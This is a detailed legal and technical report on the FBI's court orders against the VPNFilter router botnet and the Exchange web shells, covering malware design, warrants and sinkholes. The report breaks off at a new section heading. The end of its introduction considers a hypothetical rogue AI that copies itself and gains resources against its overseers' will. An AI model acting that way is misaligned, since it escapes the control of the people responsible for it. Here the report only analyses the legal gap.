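# Court orders against the VPNFilter botnet and the Exchange web shells: how they came so quickly, and whether the same could be done to a rogue AI

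## Infected networks and the court orders that can reach them

VPNFilter was a botnet, a network of infected devices that an attacker controls remotely. It was made up of hundreds of thousands of routers and small storage devices in homes and offices around the world. The US government attributed it to the Sofacy Group, a hacking group that security researchers believe to be Russian. In May 2018 a federal magistrate judge in western Pennsylvania allowed the FBI to seize toknowall.com, a domain that infected routers contacted to fetch more malicious software. The FBI pointed the domain at its own server, recorded the address of each device that contacted it, and asked owners everywhere to reboot their devices. The Department of Justice explained in *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt Advanced Persistent Threat 28 Botnet* that a reboot wiped the more dangerous part of the software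 and left a smaller part that would then call out for instructions.

The second case concerns Microsoft Exchange, which many organisations use to run their own e-mail. In January and February 2021 hacking groups used flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about to break into Exchange servers. They left behind web shells, small files that let anyone who knows the address and password run commands on the server. Microsoft announced the attacks on 2 March. Owners then cleaned thousands of machines, but hundreds of web shells were still in place at the end of March. In April a federal court in Houston let the FBI access those servers over the internet and copy and delete the web shells without asking the owners first. The Department of Justice, in *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021), warned that the FBI had not fixed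 the underlying flaws or looked for other hacking tools.

### The parts of an infected network

A home router that belongs to a botnet can carry a stranger's attack traffic during a family's video calls, usually without the family noticing. According to *Ensuring Botnets Are Not "Too Big to Investigate"*, a Department of Justice blog post from late 2016, botnets range from hundreds to millions of machines, and criminals use them to steal passwords, lock up files for ransom or flood a website with traffic until it fails.

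The attacker steers the machines through command and control, the servers, addresses and messages that carry instructions to them. If someone cuts this channel, the machines still work but get no new instructions. A botnet that depends on one such channel has a control point, which is a single domain, server, password or company through which many infected machines can be stopped at once.

Some botnets are harder to cut off. *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, contrasts two designs. In Cyclops Blink, which prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence, a small layer of infected devices passed orders to a much larger one, and the FBI disabled the whole botnet by cleaning the small layer. Kelihos, a criminal network of tens of thousands of computers, had no such layer because the infected machines passed instructions among themselves.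 The FBI had to feed false routing information into the network until the machines communicated only with an FBI server.

A domain name works like a contact in a phone. The user taps a name, the phone looks up the number, and the number can change while the name stays the same. *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Seizure Warrant*, FBI agent Michael McKeown's sworn statement behind the VPNFilter order, explains that for each ending, such as .com, a single company called the registry determines which names lead to which addresses. The registry for .com and .net is VeriSign, in Virginia, so a single court order to an American company can change where a .com name leads for every device in the world that looks it up.

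If VeriSign redirects the domain name to a harmless server, called a sinkhole, infected devices contact that server instead, and it can record their addresses. Under US law, a pen-trap order lets investigators record who contacts a server but not the content of the messages. McKeown proposed the same limit for VPNFilter, so the FBI's servers would collect the address of each infected device but none of the content it sent.

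A web shell is like a side door with its own keypad that a burglar added during a break-in. Exchange customers who installed Microsoft's repair changed the lock on the front door, but the side door still opened for anyone with the code. The repair alone therefore did not keep the hackers out, and the FBI could also get in through the web shells.

### How an agent obtains a warrant

To get a US warrant, an agent swears to a written statement of facts, called an affidavit, and takes it to a magistrate judge, a federal judge who handles warrants and other early steps in a case. The judge hears only from the government (an *ex parte* hearing), because advance warning would let a suspect hide the evidence.

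The judge has to find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the thing to be searched or seized is connected with a crime. The Supreme Court has declined to define this as a percentage. According to the Congressional Research Service, probable cause requires more than reasonable suspicion, but the government's account does not have to be more likely true than false. The judge then has little room to refuse, because under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants, a judge who finds probable cause "must issue the warrant".

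Affidavits can therefore be short and selective. McKeown's ran to fourteen pages and the Exchange affidavit to eleven. The prosecutors Lowery and McIntyre (2021) made the Exchange affidavit public, with the agent's name blacked out, through their *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents*. Both affidavits contain the same stock sentence, in which the agent promises "merely" to show that probable cause exists, not to set out everything the agent knows.

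The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution also requires a warrant to describe specifically the place to be searched and the things to be seized. A warrant for a house gives its address and a list of items. The Exchange warrant listed servers, each identified by the exact path of the web shell on it, and allowed the FBI to seize the web shells. It forbade the FBI to take any other content.

Officers normally have fourteen days to carry out a warrant and must do so during the day unless they show good cause. They must also notify the owner, usually by leaving a copy of the warrant and a receipt. A judge can let them delay that notice, generally for up to thirty days, if immediate notice might, for example, lead suspects to destroy evidence. In both affidavits, the government requested permission to act at any hour and to delay notice for thirty days, but it announced both operations within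 days.

The owners of the Exchange servers were victims, but ordinary search law still allowed the government to search their servers, because the test is whether the property is connected with a crime, not whether its owner is guilty. The government can therefore get a warrant without naming a culprit.

### Damage to a protected computer

There does have to be a crime, however, and in both cases it was the one in section 1030(a)(5) of title 18 of the US Code. This is part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Berris (2023), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, sets out its three forms:

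- Under (A), a person knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and thereby intentionally causes damage, without authorization, to a protected computer.
- Under (B), a person intentionally gets into a protected computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage.
- Under (C), the break-in is again intentional and causes both damage and loss, whether or not the intruder foresaw them.

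Under form (A), prosecutors must prove two mental states at trial. The sender must know about the transmission, which almost certainly excludes someone who unknowingly forwards an infected e-mail. The sender must also intend the damage, which one appeals court described as a "conscious purpose" of causing it. McKeown relied on (A) and (B), and the Exchange affidavit relied on (A), theft of information and conspiracy.

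The statute defines "damage" more broadly than people ordinarily use the word, as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of a computer system or of the software and files on it. An Exchange server with a web shell on it could therefore be damaged even if it still delivered mail normally. The FBI argued that the unauthorized file itself impaired the server's integrity, because outsiders could use it to steal mail or install more malicious software.

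The term "protected computer" covers military and banking systems, but also any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. Courts have read that to mean, in effect, any computer connected to the internet, including home routers and fitness trackers. Computers outside the United States can qualify too, if their use affects American commerce. Because both words are read this broadly, almost any deliberate infection of somebody else's machine is a federal crime, and an agent who can show the infection has shown most of what a judge needs.

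### Ninety-four districts

For a long time, a magistrate judge could normally authorize a search only within the judge's own district, one of 94 federal judicial districts in the United States. Rule 41 made four exceptions: property that might leave the district before the search, tracking devices installed inside the district, terrorism investigations, and property in US territories or diplomatic missions. None of these covered a botnet spread across many districts unless terrorists ran it.

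In September 2013 the Department of Justice (2013) asked the federal judiciary's rules committee to change the rules on warrants. The department wrote that when a suspect hides a computer's location, investigators can't tell which judge to ask for a warrant. Five months earlier Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Houston, had refused a warrant for that reason and because the government had not explained how it would find the right machine. The Exchange warrant came from the same federal district eight years later. The department also wrote that a large botnet investigation would probably need action in all 94 districts, and that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants was "impossible as a practical matter".

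The second complaint is weaker than the first. When investigators do not know where a computer is, they cannot show any judge that it is in that judge's district, however many applications they file. With a botnet, they could in principle have gone from court to court. Lerner (2016), in *A Warrant to Hack*, an article in a Yale law journal, concluded for this reason that the amendment was not strictly necessary against botnets, though it would remove real administrative obstacles. The government had also acted against some botnets without it. According to Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, the FBI cut the number of American machines in the Coreflood botnet from almost 800,000 to under 100,000 in 2011 by giving internet providers the addresses of infected customers. In 2014 the Justice Department used a civil injunction, a court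 order in a lawsuit instead of a criminal warrant, to redirect computers infected by Gameover Zeus, a network that stole bank logins. Still, 94 near-identical affidavits would have taken time, and an attacker who heard of the first could have changed the network before the last was filed.

The change took a little over three years. The judiciary published a draft for comment in August 2014, and the Supreme Court sent the final text to Congress on 28 April 2016. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ted Poe introduced bills to block it, Congress did not pass them, and the amendment took effect on 1 December 2016 as Rule 41(b)(6), hereafter the remote-search rule. It allows a magistrate judge in any district "where activities related to a crime may have occurred" to approve a search by remote access, and to let agents "seize or copy electronically stored information", inside or outside the district.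 Part (A) applies when someone has used technology to conceal the location. Part (B), written for botnets, has three requirements:

1. The investigation concerns a violation of section 1030(a)(5).
2. The machines are protected computers that someone has damaged without authorization.
3. They are located in five or more districts.

This is narrower than the department's first proposal, a 2013 draft that covered remote searches in investigations of any crime and set no minimum number of districts.

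The Exchange warrant rested on part (B), and its affidavit named eight districts, from Massachusetts to Idaho. McKeown applied for the VPNFilter order under forfeiture law instead of the remote-search rule. Forfeiture law lets the government take property used to commit a crime. A forfeiture warrant also needs probable cause, but any federal district court can issue one, no matter where the property is. The government could have obtained the same order before December 2016.

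The remote-search rule settles only which judge may hear the request. The government must still show probable cause and describe its targets, and the rule's drafters left later cases to decide how precise that description must be when the targets are hundreds of strangers' computers. Lawyers also dispute whether permission to "seize or copy" a file includes permission to delete it. The rule gives no power over machines abroad. The Justice Department accepted in its 2013 letter that a warrant would have no effect in another country, but thought that having one would help show that a search that strayed there was reasonable.

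Critics had broader objections, which the Congressional Research Service set out in *Digital Searches and Seizures* while the amendment was before Congress. A judge who hears only the government gets little help with difficult technology, and a government that can choose among many districts may choose the friendliest. Edgar, a former legislative counsel for the American Civil Liberties Union, also raised the problem of technical review after the rule had been in use for some years. He counts the botnet operations as successes, but he worries that the magistrate judge decides whether there is probable cause and has no duty to ask whether the operation will work or what happens if it goes wrong. He wants Congress to write a separate law under which courts could take independent technical advice. He is probably right that the review is thin, but this is partly why it can be quick. A judge who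 has one narrow question and hears one party can answer in a day.

All of this law assumes that the attackers are people who break into other people's computers and stay connected to them. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts, copies itself or gains resources against the will of those responsible for it, with no person directing it, might not fit that assumption. Section 1030(a)(5) punishes "whoever" knowingly sends the harmful code, and it is unclear who that would be. The system might run on computers that it rents, which it has arguably not damaged, and it might have no domain that a registry could take away. It is therefore unclear whether the conditions that made these two orders possible, and fast, would hold for a rogue AI.

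## Seizing a domain name: the VPNFilter order of May 2018

The FBI could disrupt VPNFilter by taking over one domain name because of how infected routers looked for instructions. That domain was only a backup, and the attackers had also built a last resort that no court order to a company could shut down.

### Three stages of software

Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's security research team, published the first technical account of VPNFilter on 23 May 2018. The team had found the malware on home and small-office routers from Linksys, MikroTik, Netgear and TP-Link and on storage devices from QNAP, and believed it had been spreading quietly since at least 2016. In June the team added six more manufacturers to the list, including Asus, D-Link and Huawei. It never proved how the attackers got in, but every affected model it identified had publicly known flaws, so it was confident that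 the attackers had not needed secret ones. Routers are easy targets because they usually sit directly on the internet, run no antivirus software and seldom get updates.

The software arrived in three stages. Stage 1 was a small program meant to find a server and download stage 2 from it. It added itself to the device's list of scheduled tasks so that it started again after every reboot, whereas most malware for such devices disappears when the power goes off.

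Stage 2 could copy files, run commands and report back to a control server, but it existed only in the device's working memory, so a reboot erased it. Some versions had a command named "kill", which overwrote the beginning of the device's permanent memory and restarted the device, leaving it unusable. Few owners would have known how to repair it. Cisco Talos thought the attackers could destroy most of the devices they controlled, because they could send equivalent instructions to versions without the kill command.

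Stage 3 consisted of add-on modules for stage 2. One searched passing traffic for website passwords and for Modbus, a protocol that factories and utilities use to control machinery. Another sent the software's messages through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Researchers found more modules after the seizure. In June they described one that inserted malicious code into web pages on their way to the user. In September Cisco Talos described seven more, some of which mapped the victim's local network or turned the router into a relay for attacks elsewhere. Relayed attacks appear to come from the router's owner, and Talos was confident that the attackers wanted VPNFilter largely for this kind of cover.

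### How a router found its server

An attacker with hundreds of thousands of routers has to be able to change servers, because hosting companies and police shut servers down. If stage 1 had contained one fixed server address, a single shutdown would have stranded every router that rebooted afterwards. Stage 1 instead contained places to look for the current address, and it tried them in this order:

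1. It picked one of several accounts on Photobucket, a photo-sharing website, and downloaded the first picture in that account's gallery. The picture contained the server's address.
2. If that failed, it downloaded a picture from toknowall.com and extracted an address in the same way.
3. If that failed too, it waited for the attackers to contact the router directly with a signal that contained an address.

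Cameras and phones add notes called EXIF data to digital photographs. These can include the date, the camera model and the latitude and longitude where the picture was taken. Each coordinate has three parts (degrees, minutes and seconds), so the two together provide six numbers. An ordinary internet address consists of four numbers between 0 and 255. *VPNFilter EXIF to C2 mechanism analysed*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, showed that stage 1 calculated the four numbers from the six by simple addition. The coordinates made no sense as places. For example, one picture had a latitude of 97 degrees, although the North Pole is at 90.

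A visitor to the gallery would have seen an ordinary photo, and a router that fetches a picture from a popular website does not attract much attention. The attackers could move to a new server just by uploading a new picture, and they did not need a domain name, which a registry can take away. The Kaspersky researchers pointed out that the developers of BlackEnergy, an older malware family that shares code with VPNFilter, had generally preferred numerical addresses for this reason. The backup domain departed from that habit and gave the FBI something it could seize.

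In the third method, each router listened for the attackers to contact it directly. A court could order Photobucket to delete an account or VeriSign to redirect a domain, but here it had no comparable company to order. Contacting each router at its own address exposed the attackers more than leaving a picture on a public website did. They may well have had the addresses, since stage 2 sent each device's public address to the control server.

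### From a router in Pittsburgh to a federal judge

Someone registered toknowall.com in December 2015, according to a 2019 Cisco Talos retrospective. The registration records listed the name Hew Donnatan and an address in Plymouth, England. McKeown, the FBI agent who swore the VPNFilter affidavit, warned that registrars do not check such details. The FBI instead reached the botnet through a victim.

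On 21 August 2017 FBI agents in Pittsburgh interviewed a woman whose home router had been behaving suspiciously. She said she had not let anyone install software on it. She gave the agents the router and allowed them to tap her home network. Through the tap they saw the router trying to open a particular Photobucket account. This, together with other information from the investigation, convinced them that the router carried malware.

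McKeown does not mention toknowall.com at this point in his account, probably because agents could not have learned the name just by watching the router's traffic. A router that can still get its picture from Photobucket never tries the backup domain, so somebody had to take the software apart to find it.

On or about 9 March 2018 the FBI met an expert, whom McKeown does not name, who had downloaded several samples of router malware from VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. Two of the samples tried to contact the same Photobucket account as the Pittsburgh router, and both contained toknowall.com as a backup. One listed four Photobucket accounts and the other twelve, several of them under celebrity names such as katyperry45. A second expert then examined the same samples and worked out the order in which the malware used the picture, the backup domain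 and the server. McKeown describes no other step between August and March, but he says he left some things out.

Both experts also thought they recognised the author. VPNFilter used an altered version of RC4, a standard encryption method, that they had seen only in BlackEnergy, which hackers had used in the December 2015 attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors that affected about 225,000 customers. McKeown relied on this link to connect VPNFilter with the Sofacy Group. But Cisco Talos said the overlap was not definitive, and the Kaspersky researchers thought the encryption code alone supported only a low-confidence link. They added that most security companies had treated Sandworm, the group behind BlackEnergy, as separate from Sofacy. Their doubt about the label looks reasonable in hindsight, because Shadowserver (2022) reported that American and British agencies had named Sandworm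 as the operator of Cyclops Blink, the botnet that replaced VPNFilter.

The dispute over attribution did not affect the warrant. McKeown had to show that the domain was used in a crime, and the malware, installed on a router without the owner's consent, was good evidence of that, whichever Russian group had written it.

Cisco Talos had meanwhile been studying the botnet for several months with other companies and law enforcement, and had planned to finish its research before publishing. On 8 May 2018 its researchers saw a sharp rise in new infections, almost all of them in Ukraine. Most of the infected routers there also used a different control server from those in the rest of the world. The team knew about the shared BlackEnergy code and feared that an attack on Ukraine was close, so it immediately began preparing to publish what it had. A second surge followed on 17 May.

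The researchers later listed several dates on which the attackers might have struck. The Ukrainian security service suspected the Champions League final in Kyiv on 26 May. Other candidates were a religious holiday two days later, Ukraine's Constitution Day in late June, and the anniversary of NotPetya, destructive malware that had hit Ukraine on 27 June 2017. Cisco Talos admitted that nobody would ever know what kind of attack the hackers had intended. The evidence for an imminent attack was the timing and location of the new infections, plus a command that could destroy routers. That seems enough to justify publishing early, but it does not show that the attackers had chosen a day.

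Before publishing, the team gave its technical findings to law enforcement and the members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share data about attacks. On Tuesday 22 May McKeown swore his affidavit before Lisa Pupo Lenihan, a magistrate judge in Pittsburgh, and she issued the seizure warrant the same day. Charles Eberle, a federal prosecutor, also signed the application for a pen-trap order that day. On Wednesday 23 May the FBI took control of the domain, Cisco Talos published its findings, and the Department of Justice announced the operation.

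The Daily Beast's *FBI Seizes Control of Russian Botnet* had this sequence right at the time, but other accounts confused it. CyberScoop's *FBI shuts down domain behind Russian ‘VPNFilter’ botnet* put the public disclosure on Tuesday and the seizure order on Wednesday. In an Internet Society article, *To Tackle the VPNFilter Botnet, It’s Going to Take Help*, Kolkman (2018) wrote that the FBI obtained its court orders on the day Cisco Talos published. But the warrant is dated 22 May, so Lenihan had already signed it by then. Kolkman may be right about the pen-trap order, which Courthouse News reported as issued on Wednesday. The judge dated that order by hand, in May, and the exact day comes from the Courthouse News report. Either way, the court had both requests by the day before the disclosure.

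### The order to VeriSign

The heading of the *Warrant of Seizure and Sealing Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania describes it as a seizure *in rem*, meaning an action against a thing instead of a person. The thing was the domain name, which the government treated as personal property, like a car or a bank balance, that somebody had used to commit computer crimes.

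The legal authority came from two statutes. Under section 1030(i) of title 18, a court that sentences someone for hacking must also order that person to give up any personal property used in the crime. Section 1030(j) applies to the property itself and provides that "no property right shall exist" in it. For procedure, section 1030 borrows a forfeiture law from title 21, the part of the US Code that deals with food and drugs. Section 853(f) of that title allows the government to seize the property before any trial, with a warrant that it requests in the same manner as a search warrant. The judge has to find two things:

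- There is probable cause to believe that the property would be subject to forfeiture if someone were convicted.
- A protective order, which forbids people to dispose of the property, may not be enough to keep it available.

McKeown quoted the second condition but did not argue it separately, and Lenihan's warrant contains an express finding only on probable cause. McKeown could easily have met the condition by explaining that whoever holds a domain can point it at a computer anywhere in the world by changing one record, and that foreign hackers were unlikely to obey an American protective order. Still, the judge seems to have required very little on this point.

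The seizure was also provisional. VeriSign had to hold the domain until forfeiture proceedings ended, when all rights in it would pass to the United States. Those proceedings anticipate a conviction, so the procedure assumes there is somebody to convict, which would be a problem with a rogue AI.

Section 853(l) lets the government apply to any federal district court, which helps more with a domain name than with most property. The registrant of toknowall.com claimed to live in Plymouth, the registrar was a company in the Bahamas, and the registry was in Virginia. The court in Pittsburgh, whose district had an infected router and an FBI office that had been investigating for nine months, did not need to decide where the domain name was located.

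A court order is only useful if somebody will carry it out. The obvious recipient was Internet Domain Service BS Corp, the registrar that had sold toknowall.com, but it was a Bahamian company and could probably have ignored a judge in Pittsburgh unless the authorities in the Bahamas helped. VeriSign could not ignore the judge, and it kept the record of which name servers (the computers that give out a domain's current address) were responsible for toknowall.com. That record applied no matter who had sold the domain.

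The warrant required VeriSign to lock the domain so that nobody could change it without a court order, and to replace its name servers with two listed in the warrant, both at the internet company Cloudflare. The FBI could then point the domain to its own server. Agents could deliver the order in person, by fax or by e-mail. McKeown wanted permission to act at any hour because VeriSign would choose when to make the change.

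Routers that tried the domain now reached the FBI, which did not log in to anyone's router or alter anything on it. The order could be simple largely because it concerned one entry in one company's records.

The seizure would have achieved little, however, if the Photobucket pictures had stayed online, because a router that found a working picture there would never have tried the backup domain. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on infected machines and warns their networks, reported in *VPNFilter* (2018) that the authorities had compelled Photobucket to remove the accounts at the same time. The Daily Beast and the Kaspersky researchers confirmed that the pictures were gone. The operation therefore needed the cooperation of two companies, but neither the warrant nor the pen-trap order contains any instruction to Photobucket, so it is unclear whether the company acted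 under a separate order or by choice.

### Recording who called

The government also asked a judge for a pen-trap order so that it could keep a list of the routers that contacted its server.

Such orders date from the telephone era. A pen register recorded the numbers dialled from a line, and a trap-and-trace device recorded the numbers that called it. The same law now covers internet traffic, which travels in packets. Each packet has a header, with the addresses of the sender and recipient, and a payload, which usually contains the message. An investigator with a pen-trap order may record the header. *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2018), a chapter of the U.S. Code, prohibits anyone from recording such information without an order, with some exceptions.

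The government has to do much less for a pen-trap order than for a warrant. In the Justice Department's *Application*, Eberle had to identify himself, name the investigating agency, and certify that the information was likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation, but he did not have to show probable cause. He noted that the law required no supporting facts, and that he was including some only to show that the court had authority to grant the order.

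In a footnote, Eberle questioned whether the FBI needed the order, since it would be recording who contacted its own server, as ordinary websites do. He cited a 2009 decision in a music-sharing case, in which a federal judge in Minnesota reasoned that the law cannot forbid people who receive internet messages from recording the senders' addresses, because the internet could not function if it did. Eberle still applied for the order "out of an abundance of caution".

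The caution was reasonable. The routers were trying to reach the hackers' server, and they reached the FBI only because VeriSign had changed a record. A defence lawyer could argue that the FBI had intercepted messages meant for someone else, which is different from a website keeping a log of its visitors. No court had settled that question for a seized domain, as far as Eberle's footnote indicates. Getting an order guarded against that argument with little effort, since the application ran to six pages and the judge had no evidence to weigh. The government also had a recent model in the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's 2017 *Order*, which let investigators record connections to the substitute servers they had set up against the Kelihos botnet.

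Cynthia Reed Eddy, another magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, granted the request in her *Order*. She allowed the FBI to record the addresses, dates, times and durations of the malware's messages to government servers "without geographic limitation", which mattered because most of the routers were probably abroad. She described the investigation as one of "unknown individuals", although Eberle's application had named the Sofacy Group.

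The FBI could have collected little content in any case. Vikram Thakur, a technical director at the security company Symantec, told the Daily Beast that stage 1 contacted the domain only to request more software, so it would not send the FBI anyone's browsing history or stolen files.

Eddy's order lasted sixty days. If she signed it on 23 May, it ran until 22 July, but Shadowserver was still counting calls to the domain years later. A court can extend a pen-trap order, though the 2018 court papers include no extension. Shadowserver may not have needed an order, since it is a private organisation and was recording connections to its own server. Eberle's footnote would apply to it even more clearly than to the FBI.

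### Half a million routers and 15,000 addresses

Rebooting the routers, as the Department of Justice had asked, made stage 1 start its search again. The Photobucket pictures were gone, so the search ended at the FBI's server. Shadowserver then passed the routers' addresses to internet providers and to national cyber emergency teams in other countries. Thakur said that some providers could restart a customer's router remotely and others could at least send a letter.

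Rebooting also mattered because a router already running stage 2 did not need toknowall.com. Stage 2 had its own list of control servers, which the seizure did not affect. Until such a router restarted, the attackers could in principle still send it commands, including the one that destroyed it. The department wanted as many routers as possible to contact the seized domain before the attackers understood what had happened.

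Cisco Talos had estimated that VPNFilter had infected at least 500,000 devices in at least 54 countries, but far fewer contacted the sinkhole. Shadowserver counted about 14,000 different IP addresses there a day in 2018, roughly half of them in Ukraine. The highest daily count was 14,966, on 24 July 2018, or about 3 percent of the estimate.

Part of the gap arises because Cisco Talos estimated the total number of infected devices, while Shadowserver counted the addresses that contacted one server on one day. A router whose owner ignored the advice to restart it could keep running stage 2 and never contact the domain. The peak came two months after the seizure, which is consistent with routers restarting gradually as owners followed the advice or the power failed.

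Some routers tried the domain but could not reach it. Trend Micro, a security company that later studied the remaining infections, pointed out that some security products and address-lookup providers blocked toknowall.com because it was by then well known as malicious. Cisco had blocked the malicious domains for its customers when it published its findings, which protected them but would also have hidden their routers from Shadowserver.

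Other owners probably removed the malware before their routers contacted the seized domain. A factory reset deletes stage 1 as well as stage 2, and Cisco Talos had recommended one from the start. Netgear and MikroTik told customers that new firmware would remove the infection.

The estimate may also have been too high. Cisco Talos and its partners worked partly from the behaviour of devices they described as potentially infected, and they did not publish enough detail for others to repeat the calculation. Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes. The 500,000 figure is a reasonable description of how serious the threat looked in May 2018, but it is a poor measure of what the court order did. The 15,000 addresses a day are better evidence of that, though they miss any router that connected only on other days.

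The effect on the attackers is harder to judge. About a week after the seizure, Security Affairs reported that the security firms GreyNoise Intelligence and JASK believed the hackers were trying to rebuild the botnet through new infections. By September 2018, Cisco Talos thought that VPNFilter had been "entirely neutralized". It had seen no sign of the attackers contacting routers still waiting for a signal. In CyberScoop's *Researchers are still using lessons from VPNFilter to track threats*, published a year after the seizure, Martin Lee of Cisco Talos said that taking the domain had effectively killed the botnet, but that defenders could never be certain how an adversary would respond.

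Lee is probably right that the botnet was finished as a working tool, but the seizure may not have been the only cause. On or around the same day, the Photobucket accounts disappeared, security companies began blocking the malware, and its methods became public. Hackers who depend on secrecy might have abandoned the network after that even if they had kept the domain.

### A sinkhole without a picture

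In January 2021, more than two and a half years after the seizure, Trend Micro and Shadowserver found that 5,447 devices were still contacting the sinkhole on a single day. They also found a flaw in the sinkhole that came from the way stage 1 worked.

A typical sinkhole only records which devices connect to it, but stage 1 needed a picture with an address in it. When the sinkhole returned no valid picture, stage 1 responded as if the backup server were offline and went on to its last step, waiting for a signal. The seizure had therefore kept the attackers from using the domain, but it had also moved routers into the one mode that did not depend on any company. Shadowserver had warned in 2018 that the attackers could still control such routers, though only by connecting to them directly. Researchers had by then published how the waiting mode worked, so other criminals could have used it too.

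To test how many routers were exposed, Trend Micro built a signal like those the attackers would have sent, but with the address of a Shadowserver server in place of their own. Shadowserver sent it to the 5,447 devices. Of these, 1,801 (33 percent) answered, and 363 (7 percent) went on to contact the Shadowserver server, as the attackers had designed them to do. Trend Micro concluded that anyone who understood the malware could have taken over those 363.

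The 1,801 figure is harder to interpret because a router might answer merely because it was reachable from the internet, whether or not the malware had processed the signal. Trend Micro thought that a firewall had stopped some infected routers among the 1,801 from connecting, so the 363 are best read as a minimum. The test also went further than the 2018 orders, because the researchers sent routers a message that made them act, whereas the orders had let the FBI record the routers that called.

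Trend Micro fixed the flaw with the attackers' own technique. Its researchers wrote a short program that put the address of a Shadowserver server into the GPS fields of an ordinary picture, and gave the picture to Shadowserver to place on the sinkhole. A router that contacted toknowall.com would then receive the picture, extract the address and contact that server for stage 2, which Shadowserver would not supply. Because stage 1 had found an address, it would not go into waiting mode.

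The FBI could have done something similar in 2018, when the method for hiding an address in a picture was already public. There may have been a legal reason not to, since Eddy's order allowed the FBI only to record connections, and a reply that steered the malware on thousands of strangers' routers might have required different authority. This is a guess, because the court papers do not discuss the possibility. Some routers were open to takeover for more than two years because the sinkhole sent them no reply.

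The repair works only while someone keeps the domain and server running, and it does not remove stage 1 from any router. Many owners cannot remove it themselves. Internet providers often supply the router and keep the login, so the customer cannot install new firmware, and some manufacturers offer none.

In its next public account, in February 2022, Shadowserver wrote that a long tail of infected devices remained. It gave no new total but noted that the daily count hardly varied between weekdays and weekends, as one would expect of routers that people leave switched on. Trend Micro expected the infections to continue for years, until the owners replaced the devices.

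## Searching servers from a distance: the Exchange warrant of April 2021

The VPNFilter seizure left the malware on the routers. Three years later the FBI got permission to enter hundreds of Exchange servers and delete the hackers' web shells itself. There was no domain to seize, because a web shell waits for the attacker to contact it, much as an infected router did once VPNFilter had tried every source for a server address. The servers also belonged to many different organisations, so no single company could shut the attackers out of all of them.

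### Two months without a repair

DevCore, a security consultancy in Taiwan, began looking for flaws in Exchange in October 2020. On 10 December it found one that let an outsider send requests to a server as if they came from the server itself. By 30 December it had found another, which let an attacker who had used the first write a file to any folder on the machine. Together, the two flaws were enough to plant a web shell. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructed these dates and found that DevCore reported both flaws to Microsoft on 5 January 2021.

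Attackers were already using the flaws. Volexity, an American security firm, spotted attacks on 6 January and later traced the traffic back to 3 January, two days before DevCore's report. Dubex, a Danish firm, saw attacks on its clients on 18 January and told Microsoft on 27 January. Volexity sent its own warning on 2 February. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that Microsoft told Dubex on 8 February that it had escalated the matter, but did not confirm the flaw to the firm before publishing a repair. Microsoft knew about the two most important flaws after the first two days of the attacks but had no repair to offer, although accounts of the attack, including the government's, usually describe the flaws as unknown to the company.

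Microsoft (2021) attributed the early attacks to a group it named Hafnium, which it believed was state-sponsored and operated from China. Hafnium usually targeted infectious disease researchers, law firms, universities, defence contractors, think tanks and charities. Once the hackers had a web shell on a server, they copied the part of its memory that holds login details, exported mailboxes, compressed the stolen files and sent them out. They could also download the organisation's address book.

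This fairly quiet phase ended on 26 and 27 February, when attackers began scanning the whole internet and planting web shells on any vulnerable server they found. Microsoft had planned to publish its repair on 9 March, its regular monthly date, but released it on 2 March. Its announcement described the attacks as "limited and targeted", which was out of date by then. On 3 March, according to KrebsOnSecurity's timeline, attackers were breaking into thousands more servers every hour. Microsoft added a note on 5 March that several other groups were attacking servers that lacked the repair.

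The Department of Justice wrote that the other groups followed in early March, after Microsoft had made the flaws public. But Unit 42 found signs of them in the last days of February, when it saw web shells with six different passwords, and the security firm ESET identified three groups at work in the same few days. One of the passwords, from 28 February, was "orange", perhaps a reference to Orange Tsai, the DevCore researcher who had reported the flaws. Newspapers reported in March that Microsoft was investigating how attackers had come to use the exact method he had shared with the company. By 10 March ESET had counted at least ten groups.

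Nobody knows exactly how many servers they broke into. KrebsOnSecurity reported on 5 March that the hackers had installed back doors in at least 30,000 organisations in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. The FBI agent who swore the Exchange affidavit cited press reports of at least 60,000 victims worldwide. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, told a sceptical reader that such numbers come from large internet and hosting providers, which estimate what share of the vulnerable machines on their networks look infected and then pool their figures. The totals are therefore rough, but even the lowest is far too many victims for the FBI to handle one at a time.

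On 10 March the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps organisations defend their networks, published a warning titled *Compromise of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021). The agencies thought that foreign governments and criminals were probably both using the flaws, and that the attacks could affect tens of thousands of systems in the United States. The warning listed victims in local government, universities, farming, law, power supply and drug-making. The agencies expected more theft of data, ransom demands and possibly destructive attacks, and warned that hackers might sell their access to other criminals.

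### A repaired server with a web shell on it

Exchange includes a website where staff can read their mail in a browser. The server stores the site's pages as files in a folder. When a browser asks for a page whose name ends in .aspx, the server runs the code in that file and sends back the result. A web shell is another .aspx file in the folder.

Microsoft's repair stopped outsiders from adding files to the folder but did not remove those already there, as Unit 42 warned at the time. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, made the same point in *Cybersecurity* (2022).

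Owners therefore had to secure the server and evict any intruder, and the second job was much harder. The FBI and CISA advised those with the right skills to copy the server's memory and logs and search them for traces of an intruder. Everyone else was to disconnect the server at once, then remove every account the attackers controlled and every means they had of getting back in. But an owner who cannot read the logs will probably not find the accounts either, and an organisation that disconnects its mail server loses its e-mail. A small firm might understandably have installed the repair and stopped there. CISA insisted on both jobs in its guidance page, *Remediating Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021), because securing a server does not evict an intruder who is already inside.

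### Bringing companies into the response

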